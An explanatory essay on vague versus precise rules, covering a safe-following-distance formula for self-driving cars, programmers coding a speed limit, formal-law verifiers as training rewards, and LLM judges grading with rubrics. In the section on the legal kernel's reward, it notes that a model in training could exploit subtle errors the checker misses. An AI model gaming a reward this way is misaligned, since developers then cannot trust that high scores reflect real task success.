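Moving the threshold usually reduces one kind of error and increases the other. If the council bans wheeled things that weigh more than 25 kg, it keeps out mopeds but also most electric wheelchairs. Raising the limit to 150 kg lets in both. No weight limit will separate the two, because weight isn't what makes a moped dangerous and a wheelchair acceptable. The council needs a second condition, such as an exemption for mobility aids, but each added condition gives the keepers another thing to check and possibly another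 word to argue about.

A vague rule also leads to errors, because keepers who use their own judgment sometimes judge badly. Suppose 1,000 visitors bring something on wheels, and the motor test gives the wrong result for 20 of them, while keepers using their own judgment would get 50 wrong. The test makes fewer errors, but they all fall on visitors in electric wheelchairs, who are turned away every time. The keepers' mistakes would be spread more widely. The council may reasonably care about how the errors are spread as well as how many there are.

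### Deciding in advance or at the time

In *Rules versus Standards* (1992), the legal economist Louis Kaplow asked when a precise test is worth writing. He distinguished *rules*, whose content lawmakers settle before people act, from *standards*, which lawmakers leave partly for a judge to settle afterwards. A ban on driving faster than 55 miles per hour is a rule, while a ban on driving at an excessive speed is a standard.

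Kaplow compares the work that rules and standards require. A good rule takes more work to write, because somebody has to find out which speeds are dangerous and choose a number. A standard is easier to write, but everyone who has to obey it must predict what a judge will say, and every judge must work out the answer. Rules therefore save work overall when similar cases come up often. If a rule takes 40 hours longer to write than a standard and saves six minutes in each case, it makes up the extra time after 400 cases. A speed limit on a busy road reaches that point quickly, because thousands of drivers use the road every day. For an unusual kind of accident that may never happen, it makes more sense to use a standard and let a judge decide the case if it arises.

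He also argues, against the common view, that standards are not more accurate just because they can take everything into account. A rule can be as detailed as its writer likes. For example, it can set different speed limits for rain, fog and heavy traffic. Comparing a simple rule with a subtle standard confuses the choice between rules and standards with the choice between simple and complicated law.

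Computers may make complicated rules more practical. Robinson's *A Normative Evaluation of Algorithmic Law* discusses laws that a predictive algorithm fits to a person's attributes or to the facts of a situation. A speed limit could in principle depend on the driver, the tyres and the weather. Drivers would then need a screen to tell them their limit, which might be acceptable for speed limits but would be absurd for the rules of a park.

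Kaplow compares the cost of finding out what the law requires, while the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron is more interested in what people do when they follow it. In *Vagueness and the Guidance of Action* (2011), he argues that a standard such as "drive at a reasonable speed" can guide a driver even though it supplies no number. The driver has to look at the road, the traffic and the weather and choose a speed to suit them. A driver in thick fog can obey by slowing down, without knowing the speed at which driving becomes unreasonable.

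Some traffic laws use vague standards. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith quotes two from California, which forbid people to drive faster than is "reasonable or prudent" or to follow another vehicle more closely than is "reasonable and prudent". A precise number might guide drivers less well in some conditions, because someone who sees a limit of 55 may feel entitled to drive at 55 in fog.

Waldron's argument is weak on what happens after the driver acts. A driver who thought about the conditions and chose 40 may still get a ticket from an officer who would have chosen 30, and Holmes's concern about fair warning applies. For speed this is often tolerable, because a driver in doubt can slow down a little and lose little by it. It is harder to defend when the safe choice means giving up a lot, as with a vague tax law that could expose a business to a large penalty. The writer of an instruction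 may therefore want to keep the vague wording for the person who acts and give the grader a more precise standard.

Smith asks whether "reasonable and prudent", applied to a car with no human driver, should mean driving as well as a perfect human driver, an average one, or a computer and a human together. An engineer has to choose an answer before the car's software can follow the California rule about distance.

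### A formula for a safe distance

Human drivers have a rule of thumb for keeping a safe distance, which is to stay two seconds behind the car in front. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, by the driving-systems company Mobileye, describes the rule as an intuitive way to do this without calculating anything from speeds, reaction times or brakes. Three Mobileye researchers worked out a replacement for cars that can calculate. Their paper, *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), starts from the *duty of care*, the legal requirement to take "reasonable care" when an act could harm others. The researchers want an interpretation of this duty that matches how people understand the law, doesn't make the car so timid that it blocks traffic, and lets engineers prove that a car complies.

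For two cars in one lane, they consider the worst case they think a driver should prepare for. The front car suddenly brakes hard. The rear car takes a moment to respond and may even be speeding up during that moment, and then it brakes until it stops. The gap is safe if the cars still don't touch. The smallest safe gap, from the front of the rear car to the back of the front car, is

d = uρ + ½aρ² + (u + aρ)² / (2b) − v² / (2B),

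or zero if the result is negative. The symbols have these meanings, with values chosen here only for illustration:

- u is the speed of the rear car and v the speed of the front car, both 20 metres per second (72 km/h).
- ρ, the Greek letter rho, is the rear car's response time, 0.5 seconds.
- a is the most the rear car may accelerate during that time, 3 m/s².
- b is the least braking the rear car will then apply, 4 m/s².
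- B is the hardest braking that the rear car expects from the front car, 8 m/s².

During its response time the rear car covers 20 × 0.5 = 10 metres, plus 0.375 metres because it is accelerating, and it reaches 21.5 m/s. Braking from that speed at 4 m/s² takes another 21.5² / 8 = 57.8 metres. The front car stops in 20² / 16 = 25 metres. The rear car therefore needs a gap of 10 + 0.375 + 57.8 − 25, or about 43.2 metres.

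The answer changes a good deal if the rear car can be relied on to brake harder:

| Least braking by the rear car | Smallest safe gap | A 30 m gap | A 40 m gap (two seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 43.2 m | Too short | Too short |
| 5 m/s² | 31.6 m | Too short | Safe |
| 6 m/s² | 23.9 m | Safe | Safe |

The formula is a precise definition because anyone who uses the same values will get the same verdict. But engineers still have to judge what is "reasonable" when they choose those values. Measurements of brakes and tyres can narrow the choice, though somebody still has to decide how worn a tyre and how wet a road to allow for.

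Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that B has to be an assumption, because the rear car can't know how hard the car ahead is able to brake. A large B covers more cases but makes the car drive very defensively. If B is infinite, the car must treat every car ahead as if it were standing still. In the example, the gap would then have to be about 68 metres, which they think would prevent normal traffic. A small B allows gaps that are too short when the front car has unusually good brakes. This is the same trade-off between over- and under-inclusion as with the weight limit in the park. They argue that regulation should set reasonable values, which could differ between robots and people and between dry roads and ice.

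#### What the proof covers

A car can't always keep the required gap, because another driver may cut in. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore define the duty by how the car responds. When the gap becomes too short, the rear car may accelerate at a rate of no more than *a* during its response time, and must then brake at a rate of at least *b* until the gap is safe. If it has already stopped, it must stay stopped until the gap is safe.

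They prove that a car that obeys these rules never rear-ends the car in front. While the gap is safe, the cars can't collide, because they would first have to come too close. When the gap first becomes too short, the rear car still has just enough room to respond and stop. It either stops in time or gets back to a safe gap, where the same argument applies again. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) repeated a proof of this kind with KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about moving systems, and turned the verified model into Python code for testing cars in simulation.

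Neither proof shows that 8 m/s² is the right value for B. If the front car brakes harder than that, the guarantee no longer holds. According to *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), the model's line between assertive and aggressive driving depends on what a particular society accepts.

The definition of fault also had to be revised. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that the rule "Whoever hits the other car from behind is responsible" fails when a car rolls backwards down a hill into the car behind it. They therefore assume at first that no car ever drives backwards. Later they consider a driver who suddenly reverses into a parking space, and add a second formula for cars that are moving towards each other.

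Braun (2018) explains in *Minimum safe distance* that the first published version of the main formula wrongly treated the rear car as travelling at its top speed for the whole response time, when the car would still be accelerating. This made the gap too long by ½aρ², or 0.375 metres in the example. Thusitha Parakrama, an engineer, had noticed the mistake and posted it on LinkedIn. Braun also objected to how the first version allowed for the length of the cars. It used the average of the two lengths, which for a 20-metre truck behind a 4-metre car is 12 metres, a point in the middle of the truck. These mistakes were easy to demonstrate because the formula gave an exact distance, which an instruction to keep "a reasonable distance" would not have done.

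Most road rules can't be made precise with a formula from physics. In *Structured Natural Language for expressing Rules of the Road*, Irvine, Bruto da Costa and colleagues list phrases from ordinary rules that a self-driving car can't use as they stand, including "slow down", which doesn't specify a speed, and "only when necessary". They propose a fixed pattern for such rules: IF a condition holds, you MUST do something, UNLESS an exception applies. Some of the conditions are precise, such as another vehicle being less than 10 metres from a junction. But one of their sample rules requires an overtaking car to make sure that the "Road is Clear Ahead", and the pattern doesn't make that phrase any less vague. They acknowledge that writers can still put ambiguous terms into the pattern and that only some uses of it produce rules a tester can verify.

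### One speed limit, 52 programs

In *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Greg Conti tested whether a speed limit, which is already a number, leaves programmers any decisions to make. They asked 52 programmers to write software that would find speeding offences and issue mock tickets. According to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), the programmers were third-year computer science students at the West Point military academy and had two weeks for the work. Two of the researchers presented the paper at a Stanford conference in April 2013, as Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reported.

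All three groups received the same data. The on-board computer of a commuter's Toyota Prius had recorded the car's speed, and the researchers had compiled a realistic set of speed limits by hand. One group had to implement "the letter of the law", and another had to follow its intent. The third group worked from a written specification, which a computer scientist and a lawyer had reviewed and the researchers also explained aloud.

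The drive lasted about an hour. Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability* reports that some programs issued no tickets, while another issued one for every sensor reading above the limit. The written specification reduced the differences but didn't eliminate them.

For example, suppose the limit is 30 miles per hour and the sensor takes nine readings, one per second: 29, 31, 32, 30, 31, 36, 37, 31 and 29.

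| Programmer's decision | Tickets |
|---|---|
| One ticket for each reading above 30 | 6 |
| One ticket for each unbroken run of readings above 30 | 2 |
| One ticket for each unbroken run of readings above 35 | 1 |
| One ticket for each unbroken run of readings above 40 | 0 |

The first two programmers agree about every reading but disagree about what counts as one offence. That hardly mattered when an officer with a speed gun measured a car once. The other two added a tolerance of 5 or 10 miles per hour, which most police officers allow, according to Ars Technica. The limit doesn't imply a tolerance, but there is a reason to add one, since the test car went over the limit on hilly ground even with its cruise control set exactly at the limit.

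The programmers were students without legal training, and all worked from a single commute, so the experiment can't show how widely professionals would differ. A more careful specification could have defined exactly how to count, but whoever wrote it would have had to anticipate hills, repeated readings and tolerances. Hartzog told Ars Technica that automated enforcement requires all the decisions to be made before anyone applies the law. Kaplow would count this work as part of the cost of writing a rule.

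Practical Ethics distinguishes two complaints about a program that enforces a law: that it may get a fact wrong, and that even if it gets everything right, it may leave no room for discretion that people would want to keep. Legislators who passed speeding laws knew that the police would catch only a fraction of offenders, and may have set the fines with that in mind. A program that catches every offence applies the same wording but increases the fines a person can expect to pay for speeding.

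### Formal law as a training signal

If a program can check whether legal reasoning is correct, developers can also use it to train a language model. Heydari and Leowald (2026) propose this in *Closing the Loop*. A language model would translate statutes and court decisions into a formal language. A small separate program, the *kernel*, would check the translation, and the result would determine the model's reward. The kernel would play the same role as a verifier in training on word limits and keywords.

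Their formal language extends Catala, a programming language designed for statutes. Statutes usually give a general rule and then exceptions, and Catala has a fixed way to combine them. Suppose a park's rule is that vehicles may enter before 8 p.m., with two exceptions: ambulances may enter at any time, and vehicles over three tonnes may never enter. Catala would handle four cases as follows:

- A light ambulance triggers one exception, so it may enter.
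- A car at noon triggers no exception and meets the general condition, so it may enter.
- An ambulance of four tonnes triggers both exceptions, and the program reports a conflict.
- A car at 9 p.m. triggers no exception and doesn't meet the general condition, so the program reports that the rule gives no answer.

The last two results show where the council's rule needs work. In France, Catala helped find an error in the software that calculates family benefits. But someone still has to decide whether a given van is an ambulance and enter the answer into the council's program.

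Heydari and Leowald suggest giving full marks to a translation that passes both the kernel's basic checks and a set of tests taken from legal commentaries and worked examples. A translation that passes only the basic checks would get partial credit, and one that fails them (for instance, because it treats a date as a sum of money) would get nothing.

Deadlines suit this method well. Under the German civil code, a period triggered by an event starts the next day. A one-month period normally ends on the same date in the next month as the event, or on that month's last day if it has no such date. If the final day falls on a weekend or a holiday, the period runs to the next working day. A one-month period triggered on 31 January 2026 would end on 28 February, but that was a Saturday, so it ran until Monday 2 March. Lawyers make expensive mistakes with such calculations. Heydari and Leowald cite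 an American figure that missed deadlines account for 28% of malpractice claims.

#### Their answer to open texture

Heydari and Leowald accept that many legal questions have no single right answer, and use Hart's park rule to explain why. Their kernel certifies that the result of a calculation, such as a deadline, follows from the formal rules, but for questions of judgment it certifies only the structure of the argument.

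One of Heydari and Leowald's examples concerns the power of the US Congress to regulate trade between states. To decide whether an activity substantially affects that trade, they use a test with five factors, including whether the activity is "economic in nature". The kernel would check that the model addressed all five in the right order and gave a reason for each. It couldn't check whether the reasons were good, so a model could pass with five bad ones. Even the order involves a legal judgment. Heydari and Leowald program the test so that a law fails if the activity isn't economic, whatever the other factors show. Another lawyer might read the cases differently, and the kernel would enforce that reading just as strictly if programmed with it.

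Drawing on the philosopher John Horty, they also argue that open texture shrinks over time, because each court decision settles some doubtful cases. Suppose a court has ruled that a moped is a prohibited vehicle, because the danger from its motor and speed outweighs the fact that people ride it for fun. The next court must then prohibit a motorized scooter that is dangerous in the same way, but it must allow a child's tricycle, because the only reason given for the ban doesn't apply. The moped ruling didn't consider emergency work, so the court may decide either way about an ambulance, and its decision will bind later courts.

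This is a good account of how a rule becomes more definite, but the rule can still be vague about matters of degree. Somebody has to decide whether a scooter with a top speed of 12 km/h is fast enough to be dangerous in the way the moped is. New inventions will also keep raising considerations that no court has weighed, as Waismann would have expected.

#### How reliable the reward would be

A program can pass the kernel's check and still be wrong, so Heydari and Leowald overstate their case when they call the kernel's verdict a perfect reward signal. They say a model can't game it in the relevant sense, because the kernel never rewards what it can't certify. In their deadline example, the kernel proves that a deadline never falls before the event that triggered it. A program that mistakenly added ten days to every deadline would also pass. The worked examples would probably catch such an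 obvious error, but a model in training might find subtler ones that no example covered, much as other models learned to satisfy a word-choice constraint with a single word.

They acknowledge that if the formal program encodes the wrong rule, the kernel will still verify a wrong conclusion, a problem they call the *specification gap*. They would narrow the gap by generating many test cases automatically and by placing the code next to the text of the statute so that lawyers can review it paragraph by paragraph. They add that existing legal AI can misread a rule too, and that it can also invent cases and miscalculate. This is a fair reason to prefer their design, but not to call its reward perfect.

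Nobody has yet shown that the whole system works. Heydari and Leowald say they haven't compared it with other legal AI. The closest evidence they cite is a study of French tax law in which GPT-4.1 produced Catala code with valid syntax 88.8% of the time, though code with valid syntax can still calculate the wrong tax.

One of the cases they mention also suggests that precedent doesn't steadily settle open questions. In *Stewart v. Dutra Construction Co.*, a federal appeals court had to decide whether a dredge, a floating machine that digs up the seabed, was a "vessel". An earlier decision had held that a similar construction platform wasn't one, and the court treated the matter as settled. In 2005 the Supreme Court reversed and held that the dredge was a vessel. It relied on the U.S. Code's definition of "vessel", which is next to the definition of "vehicle" and, like it, depends on whether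 a contrivance is "capable of being used" for transport, in this case on water.

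## Rubrics graded by language models

Neither Heydari and Leowald's kernel nor a word-counting program can check whether an answer gives good reasons. Developers who want to grade such qualities usually give an LLM judge a rubric.

### From an instruction to a score

Suppose a manager asks a model to write feedback for Priya on her sales report. The feedback should have fewer than 200 words, mention that the March figures are missing, be constructive and not blame her colleagues. A developer can grade the result in four steps:

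1. Split the instruction into criteria.
2. Give each criterion a weight, which is negative if the criterion describes something unwanted.
3. Show the judge the request, the feedback and a criterion, and ask for a verdict with a short explanation.
4. Add up the weights of the criteria that the judge finds met, and divide by the total of the positive weights.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, present free software for this kind of grading. For yes-or-no criteria, their formula is

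score = (w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ) / W,

where wᵢ is the weight of criterion i, vᵢ is 1 if the judge finds it met and 0 if not, and W is the sum of the positive weights. A negative result counts as 0. Priya's feedback might get these verdicts:

| Criterion | Weight | Verdict | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The feedback has fewer than 200 words | 1 | Met | 1 |
| It mentions the missing March figures | 3 | Met | 3 |
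| Its tone is constructive | 2 | Not met | 0 |
| It blames a colleague | −1 | Met | −1 |

The positive weights add up to 6, so the score is 3/6, or 0.5. If the judge had found the tone constructive, the score would have been 5/6, or about 0.83. *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) weights every criterion equally, so the score is the share of criteria met.

Rao and Callison-Burch send the judge one criterion at a time, so that a good impression on one point doesn't affect the others. With 20 criteria and three judges, this takes 60 model calls per response. Wen and colleagues save money by having the judge assess all the criteria at once.

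### Rubrics written by experts

*ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 75 prompts for tasks such as scheduling and business writing. Experts wrote 1,559 criteria, about 21 per prompt, and labelled each one objective or subjective. Some criteria cover things the user would expect without saying so.

Before writing any criteria, the experts read several responses to the prompt and restate what the user wants and why. For example, a user might ask for help with their Spanish while fluently summarising an economics article in Spanish. A criterion based on too literal a reading of the request would reward a list of beginner's vocabulary.

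The experts then test each criterion on an LLM judge. The expert who wrote the criterion grades a sample response by hand and checks that the judge gives the same verdict, then edits the response so that the correct verdict changes and checks that the judge's verdict changes too. One criterion required a poem to "avoid alliteration", and the judge flagged the phrase "his heart". The writer fixed this by specifying poetic alliteration, meaning the repetition of stressed consonant sounds at the start of words. A second expert reviews every rubric, but the test only shows that the judge's verdicts match those of the criterion's writer on two versions of one response.

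A response passes the benchmark only if it meets every criterion. In June 2026, the highest pass rate was 40.4%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A model can score this low even if it rarely misses a criterion. With an independent 95.6% chance of meeting each of 20 criteria, it would meet them all only about 41% of the time. If its errors were also independent, a judge that wrongly failed 2% of the criteria a response had met would reject a response that met all 20 about a third of the time.

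Mehta and colleagues also used rubrics of this kind to train Qwen3-4B, a small model, on about 900 other prompts, with the share of criteria met as the reward. On prompts it hadn't seen, that share rose from 57.9% to 73.4%, almost as high as for a model about 60 times larger without this training.

The model also improved from 28.2% to 36.6% on AdvancedIF, a benchmark Meta published in 2025 with expert-written rubrics for more than 1,600 prompts. Some criteria concern instructions from earlier in a conversation, such as a request to keep a karaoke playlist suitable for families. Mehta and colleagues report that leading models scored only about 75% when Meta tested them. Meta also trained its own judge, which matched human verdicts with an F1 score of 0.728, compared with 0.515 for an ordinary LLM judge. F1 runs from 0 to 1, and both misses and false alarms lower it.

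Mehta and colleagues all work at Surge AI, which sells expert-written rubrics and training data, so it benefits if developers believe such rubrics are worth their price. The improvement on AdvancedIF is better evidence than the improvement on their own prompts, because other people wrote AdvancedIF's rubrics. But Mehta's team trained the model only once and didn't train another copy on cheaper rubrics written by a language model. Their results therefore suggest that training with rubrics works, but don't show that experts have to write them. For that claim they rely mainly on RubricBench, a 2026 study that found the same judge's accuracy differed by about 27 percentage points between human-written and model-written rubrics.

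Rao and Callison-Burch ran a smaller experiment with 402 of AdvancedIF's prompts. Training raised a similar model's average score from 0.756 to 0.795 when the judge that had supplied the rewards did the grading. When they generated new responses and had a different judge grade them, the gain was only 0.023, which could easily be chance. Because they changed both the responses and the judge, they can't tell how much of the difference came from the judge.

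### Why a yes-or-no question can still be vague

"Is the tone constructive?" is a yes-or-no question, like "Are there fewer than 200 words?", but its answer can depend on what "constructive" means. Suppose Priya's feedback politely and accurately lists faults but suggests no fixes. The answer is yes if "constructive" means "respectful", but may be no if it means "useful for improving the report". The judge has to choose one reading, and the developer receives only a 1 or a 0 for the question. The developer therefore can't tell that an overall score of 0.5 would have been 0.83 under the other reading.

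The judge's explanation may help, but it isn't a reliable record of how the judge reached the verdict. Rao and Callison-Burch warn that language models tend to justify their verdicts after the fact. By default, their software puts the verdict before the explanation, so the explanation can't have influenced the verdict unless the model reasons before answering.

Their software also lets a judge answer "cannot assess", but the default prompt reserves this verdict for problems such as garbled text or a missing attachment and tells the judge not to use it when a reasonable inference is possible. The verdict is meant for missing evidence rather than vagueness, so a judge that has all of Priya's feedback and still can't decide about the tone must say yes or no. If the developer allowed "cannot assess" here, someone would still have to decide how it affects the score. By default the software leaves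 the criterion out, which would reduce the total weight to 4 and give Priya's feedback 3/4, or 0.75.

A yes-or-no criterion can also be ambiguous. Rao and Callison-Burch had Gemini 3 Flash grade chemistry exam answers that people had already marked. The model agreed with the human marks on 31 of 32 answers when the criterion was whether the student had said that silicon's fifth electron feels a higher charge from the core of the atom. It agreed on only five of 32 when the criterion was whether the student "partially explains" how potential energy relates to ionization energy. On that criterion, it tended to give credit where the human graders hadn't.

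This may be because the rubric had a separate criterion, worth twice as much, for a full explanation. Across all answers, the human graders credited 42% of students with a full explanation and 17% with a partial one, so they can't have been counting every full explanation as partial too. They evidently took "partially" to mean "only partially". The judge received one criterion at a time and could reasonably have interpreted the word as "at least partially". Sending criteria separately may prevent one verdict from influencing another, but it also hides the context that would show what a criterion means.

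### The argument about ambiguity collapse

Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) argue in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* that this problem affects much more than exam marks. They use "ambiguity collapse" for cases in which a vague or ambiguous term has several legitimate readings and a language model picks one, bypassing the discussion through which people would normally settle the meaning.

One example is a rubric that OpenAI proposed for detecting political bias in ChatGPT. An LLM judge looks for faults such as expressing personal political opinions, covering an issue unevenly or dismissing the user's viewpoint, then gives a score. The rubric relies on terms such as "legitimate viewpoints" and "appropriate coverage", which people with different political views interpret differently.

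For example, an answer about rent control might give equal space to tenants' groups and landlords. Someone who thinks coverage should be balanced would find this appropriate, while someone who thinks it should follow the weight of economic research might call it biased. The bias score depends on which standard the judge applies, but doesn't show which one that was.

OpenAI could define appropriate coverage as equal space for each side. Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out that definitions of this kind can remove ambiguity and still leave vagueness. A judge would still have to decide whether an answer that gave one side 55% of the space met the definition.

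They describe several harms that may follow. A model and the company that built it gain the power to settle what a disputed word means, a power previously held by people who had to defend their decisions. A value judgment can look like a neutral application of the rubric. Borderline cases also go unnoticed. In 2023, a school district in Iowa used ChatGPT to look for library books that depict "sex acts", because a new law prohibited such books. The Bible is a borderline case, but the librarians couldn't learn that from a plain yes or no. People who sort the books themselves may reconsider the categories when a book doesn't fit.

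People also choose between readings without saying so, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues think the problem is worse with language models for three reasons. A single model can apply its reading to a huge number of cases. People often treat its polished answer as final. And a court or professional body usually has to give reasons and allow some kind of appeal, while a model's verdict may come with neither.

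There is also a good case for using language models. Supporters of using them in legal interpretation argue that they are cheaper and more consistent than judges choosing among dictionaries, and may come closer to how most people would read the text. Consistency matters at least as much to a developer comparing two chatbots for political bias. If one person graded the first chatbot by the equal-space standard and another graded the second by the weight of research, the difference between the scores would mean very little.

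Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that a model often has to choose one reading to be useful, and object only when that choice leads to one of the harms. They explain how the harms could arise and give examples, but don't measure how common they are.

Consistency is a good reason to use one reading throughout a comparison, but not to prefer that reading over another. Hart's judge was also consistent in applying an invented test for vehicles. People need to know the standard behind a bias score to challenge it, and a company can publish its standard and still apply it consistently. To do so, the company also has to keep the same judge model, because a newer one may read the same rubric differently.

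Gur-Arieh and colleagues also discuss a study by He and colleagues, in which several models judged scenarios by rules that Anthropic had written for its own models. On the rule about what benefits humanity, the models disagreed in 85% of scenarios. He and colleagues treat such disagreement as a fault to remove, while Gur-Arieh and colleagues see it as a sign that reasonable people could disagree too. Gur-Arieh and colleagues add that agreement might be more worrying, because it would suggest that only one reading was correct. The 85% figure alone doesn't support either view, because some of the models may have misunderstood a scenario. Checking this would require reading the models' reasons or asking people to judge the same scenarios.

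### How well judges find broken instructions

Wen and colleagues tested 22 judges against human verdicts. They collected 842 instructions and 6,011 responses, and people decided which constraints each response had followed. Fourteen of the judges were general language models that received a list of the constraints and judged whether each one had been followed. A separate group of people did the same task for comparison.

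| Grader | Recognising followed constraints (F1) | Recognising broken constraints (F1) | Ranking responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.923 | 0.744 | 0.755 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.909 | 0.681 | 0.609 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.887 | 0.610 | 0.525 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.880 | 0.531 | 0.422 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.751 | 0.297 | 0.089 |

The last column shows how well each grader's scores rank responses to the same instruction, compared with the human verdicts. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no relation.

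Gemini 3 Pro, the best judge, was almost as good as people at recognising constraints that a response had followed, but less reliable at recognising ones it had broken. The responses followed about three quarters of the constraints, so a judge that marked every constraint as followed would still be right most of the time. Newer models may do better.

Judges generally did better on constraints about numbers and format than on constraints about style or *situation*, where a grader has to understand the social context. Wen and colleagues suggest that yes-or-no verdicts may not suit style and situation constraints.

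The gap between judges and people was also widest for style and situation. Vagueness alone should have given people as much trouble as the judges, so some of the judges' errors must come from failing to understand things that people can. A better model could correct those errors without any change to the criterion.

However, the benchmark contains fewer borderline cases than ordinary use would. Wen and colleagues removed instructions with ambiguous constraints, and annotators who gave different verdicts discussed the case until they agreed. For the rankings, two people reviewed each pair of responses, and the benchmark includes only the 71.2% of pairs that both accepted. A judge could do well on these cases but poorly on cases that would have divided the annotators.

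The results support splitting an instruction into criteria. When judges compared whole responses without the list of constraints, GLM-4.6's ranking score fell from 0.422 to 0.270 and Gemini 3 Flash's fell from 0.572 to 0.513. An LLM judge can also be useful for some constraints that involve counting. To check "ten titles, each no more than eight words", a program would first have to find the titles, which is hard if they appear within other text.

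Taking the majority verdict from several runs of a judge helped a little. With seven votes, GLM-4.6 rose from 0.422 to 0.484, but Qwen3-32B rose only from 0.285 to 0.298. Voting can correct an occasional error, but not one that recurs because the judge misreads a criterion the same way every time.

### Two judges with the same rubrics

Rao and Callison-Burch also compared two judges directly, using three AI research assistants and 65 questions about AI research. The questions came with 931 yes-or-no criteria written by people with experience in the field. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each applied every criterion to all three assistants, which makes 2,793 pairs of verdicts. They agreed on 78.5% of them and disagreed on about 600. These were the average scores:

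| Research assistant | Scored by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Scored by Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini DeepResearch | 0.692 | 0.810 |
| OpenAI DeepResearch | 0.620 | 0.771 |
| Grok3 DeepSearch | 0.579 | 0.618 |

Gemini 3 Flash gave all three assistants higher scores than Claude did, by about 0.10 on average. If all criteria are weighted equally, this implies that Gemini marked the criterion "met" and Claude marked it "not met" in roughly three quarters of their disagreements. OpenAI's assistant gained even more than Google's, so favouritism toward Google's own assistant can't be the only explanation.

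One judge may have been more lenient about whether an answer met a criterion, or the other may have missed relevant passages. We can't tell which judge was right without human verdicts on the same answers. The judges disagreed on 27.9% of verdicts for criteria about critical analysis, compared with 14–15% for criteria about listing things or going into depth. Rao and Callison-Burch sorted the criteria by keywords, so the groups are rough and can overlap. Even so, it makes sense that graders would agree more easily on whether an answer lists something than on whether it analyses something critically.

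The two judges, Claude and Gemini, ranked the assistants in the same order overall. But they agreed on the full order for only 15 of the 65 individual questions, and random rankings would have agreed on about 11. The difference between the top two assistants was statistically significant with Claude as the judge but not with Gemini.

These differences would matter to a developer who changed judges in the middle of a project. OpenAI's assistant would appear to improve from 0.620 to 0.771, although its answers hadn't changed. Its new score would be higher than the 0.692 that the first judge gave the leading assistant.

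### When one judge keeps giving the same verdict

Two judges can disagree often even if each is very consistent. Shergadwala had judges repeatedly grade the same outputs from the two HR applications, which wrote performance reviews and statements of career goals. The judges repeated their yes-or-no verdicts more than 99% of the time for both objective and subjective criteria.

Shergadwala then measured how often the judges repeated their reasons. A program extracted the main part of each explanation, such as a reported word count or a quoted phrase, and grouped explanations that were nearly identical. The stability of the reasons is the size of the largest group as a percentage of all runs.

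| Type of criterion | Same verdict | Same reason |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts | Over 99% | As low as about 19% |
| Tone and other subjective qualities | Over 99% | 35–83% |
| Finding named items in the text | Over 99% | Over 90% |

A figure of 19% would mean that the judge's most common word count came up only about four times in 20 runs. The verdicts can still be right when the reviews are well under the 200-word limit. But the same judge might pass a 205-word review, and no one could predict that mistake from its verdicts on shorter reviews.

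The figures for tone are harder to interpret because the program grouped only explanations with very similar wording. It may have separated "it suggests next steps" from "it proposes improvements", which give much the same reason. The judges' reasons may therefore have varied less than the figures suggest.

The 99% figure shows how consistently a grading model answers when it gets the same text and prompt again. It doesn't show that "Does the output have a constructive tone?" has a definite answer. A model that leans strongly towards calling a canoe a vehicle will do so in almost every run, although the American judges in Tobia's survey were divided. Most of those judges would probably also have repeated their own answers if he had asked them again the next day. To learn whether a question has a definite answer, a tester has to change something that shouldn't affect the answer, such as the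 grader or an unimportant detail of the wording.

A verdict that changes between runs doesn't prove that a criterion is vague. A judge may pass a 201-word text in one run and fail it in the next because it can't count reliably, even when the developer has said exactly how to count words.

Shergadwala's study is also small. All its criteria came from the prompts of two applications in the same field, so the percentages may not hold for other kinds of instruction. The application that wrote the reviews had been told what tone to use, and most of its reviews may have been clearly constructive. In that case, any competent grader should reach more than 99% agreement on tone. A harder test would use reviews that experienced managers disagree about. If a judge still gave the same verdict on each one 99% of the time, that consistency would have to come from the judge, since managers applying the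 same criterion had disagreed.

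## Agreement among graders as a measure of checkability

To find out whether "Is the tone constructive?" has a definite answer, a developer can ask several managers to grade the same performance reviews and see how often their verdicts match. Researchers often treat this *inter-grader agreement* as a measure of how clear a criterion is. But the same managers may agree more or less often if they grade different reviews or choose from a different set of verdicts, even if the criterion's wording stays the same.

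### Three measures

*Percentage agreement* is the share of cases on which graders give the same verdict. If two managers grade 100 reviews and give the same verdict on 86, their percentage agreement is 86%. Agreement can be high by chance, because two people who pass almost everything will often agree even if they haven't read the reviews. If each passes 90% at random, both will pass about 81 reviews (0.9 × 0.9) and both will fail about one (0.1 × 0.1), so they will agree on about 82.

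*Cohen's kappa* corrects for agreement of this kind. If p is the share of cases on which two graders agree, and e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them passes a response, then

κ = (p − e) / (1 − e).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and a negative value means less. Two pairs of managers who each agree on 86 reviews can have very different kappas:

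| | Both managers pass 90 | Both managers pass 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that both pass | 83 | 43 |
| Reviews that both fail | 3 | 43 |
| Reviews on which they disagree | 14 | 14 |
| Agreement expected by chance | 82% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.22 | 0.72 |

In the first column, kappa is (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.22. Each manager fails ten reviews, but only three of these are the same. This should worry a developer who wants to catch unconstructive reviews, even though the managers agree on 86% of reviews overall.

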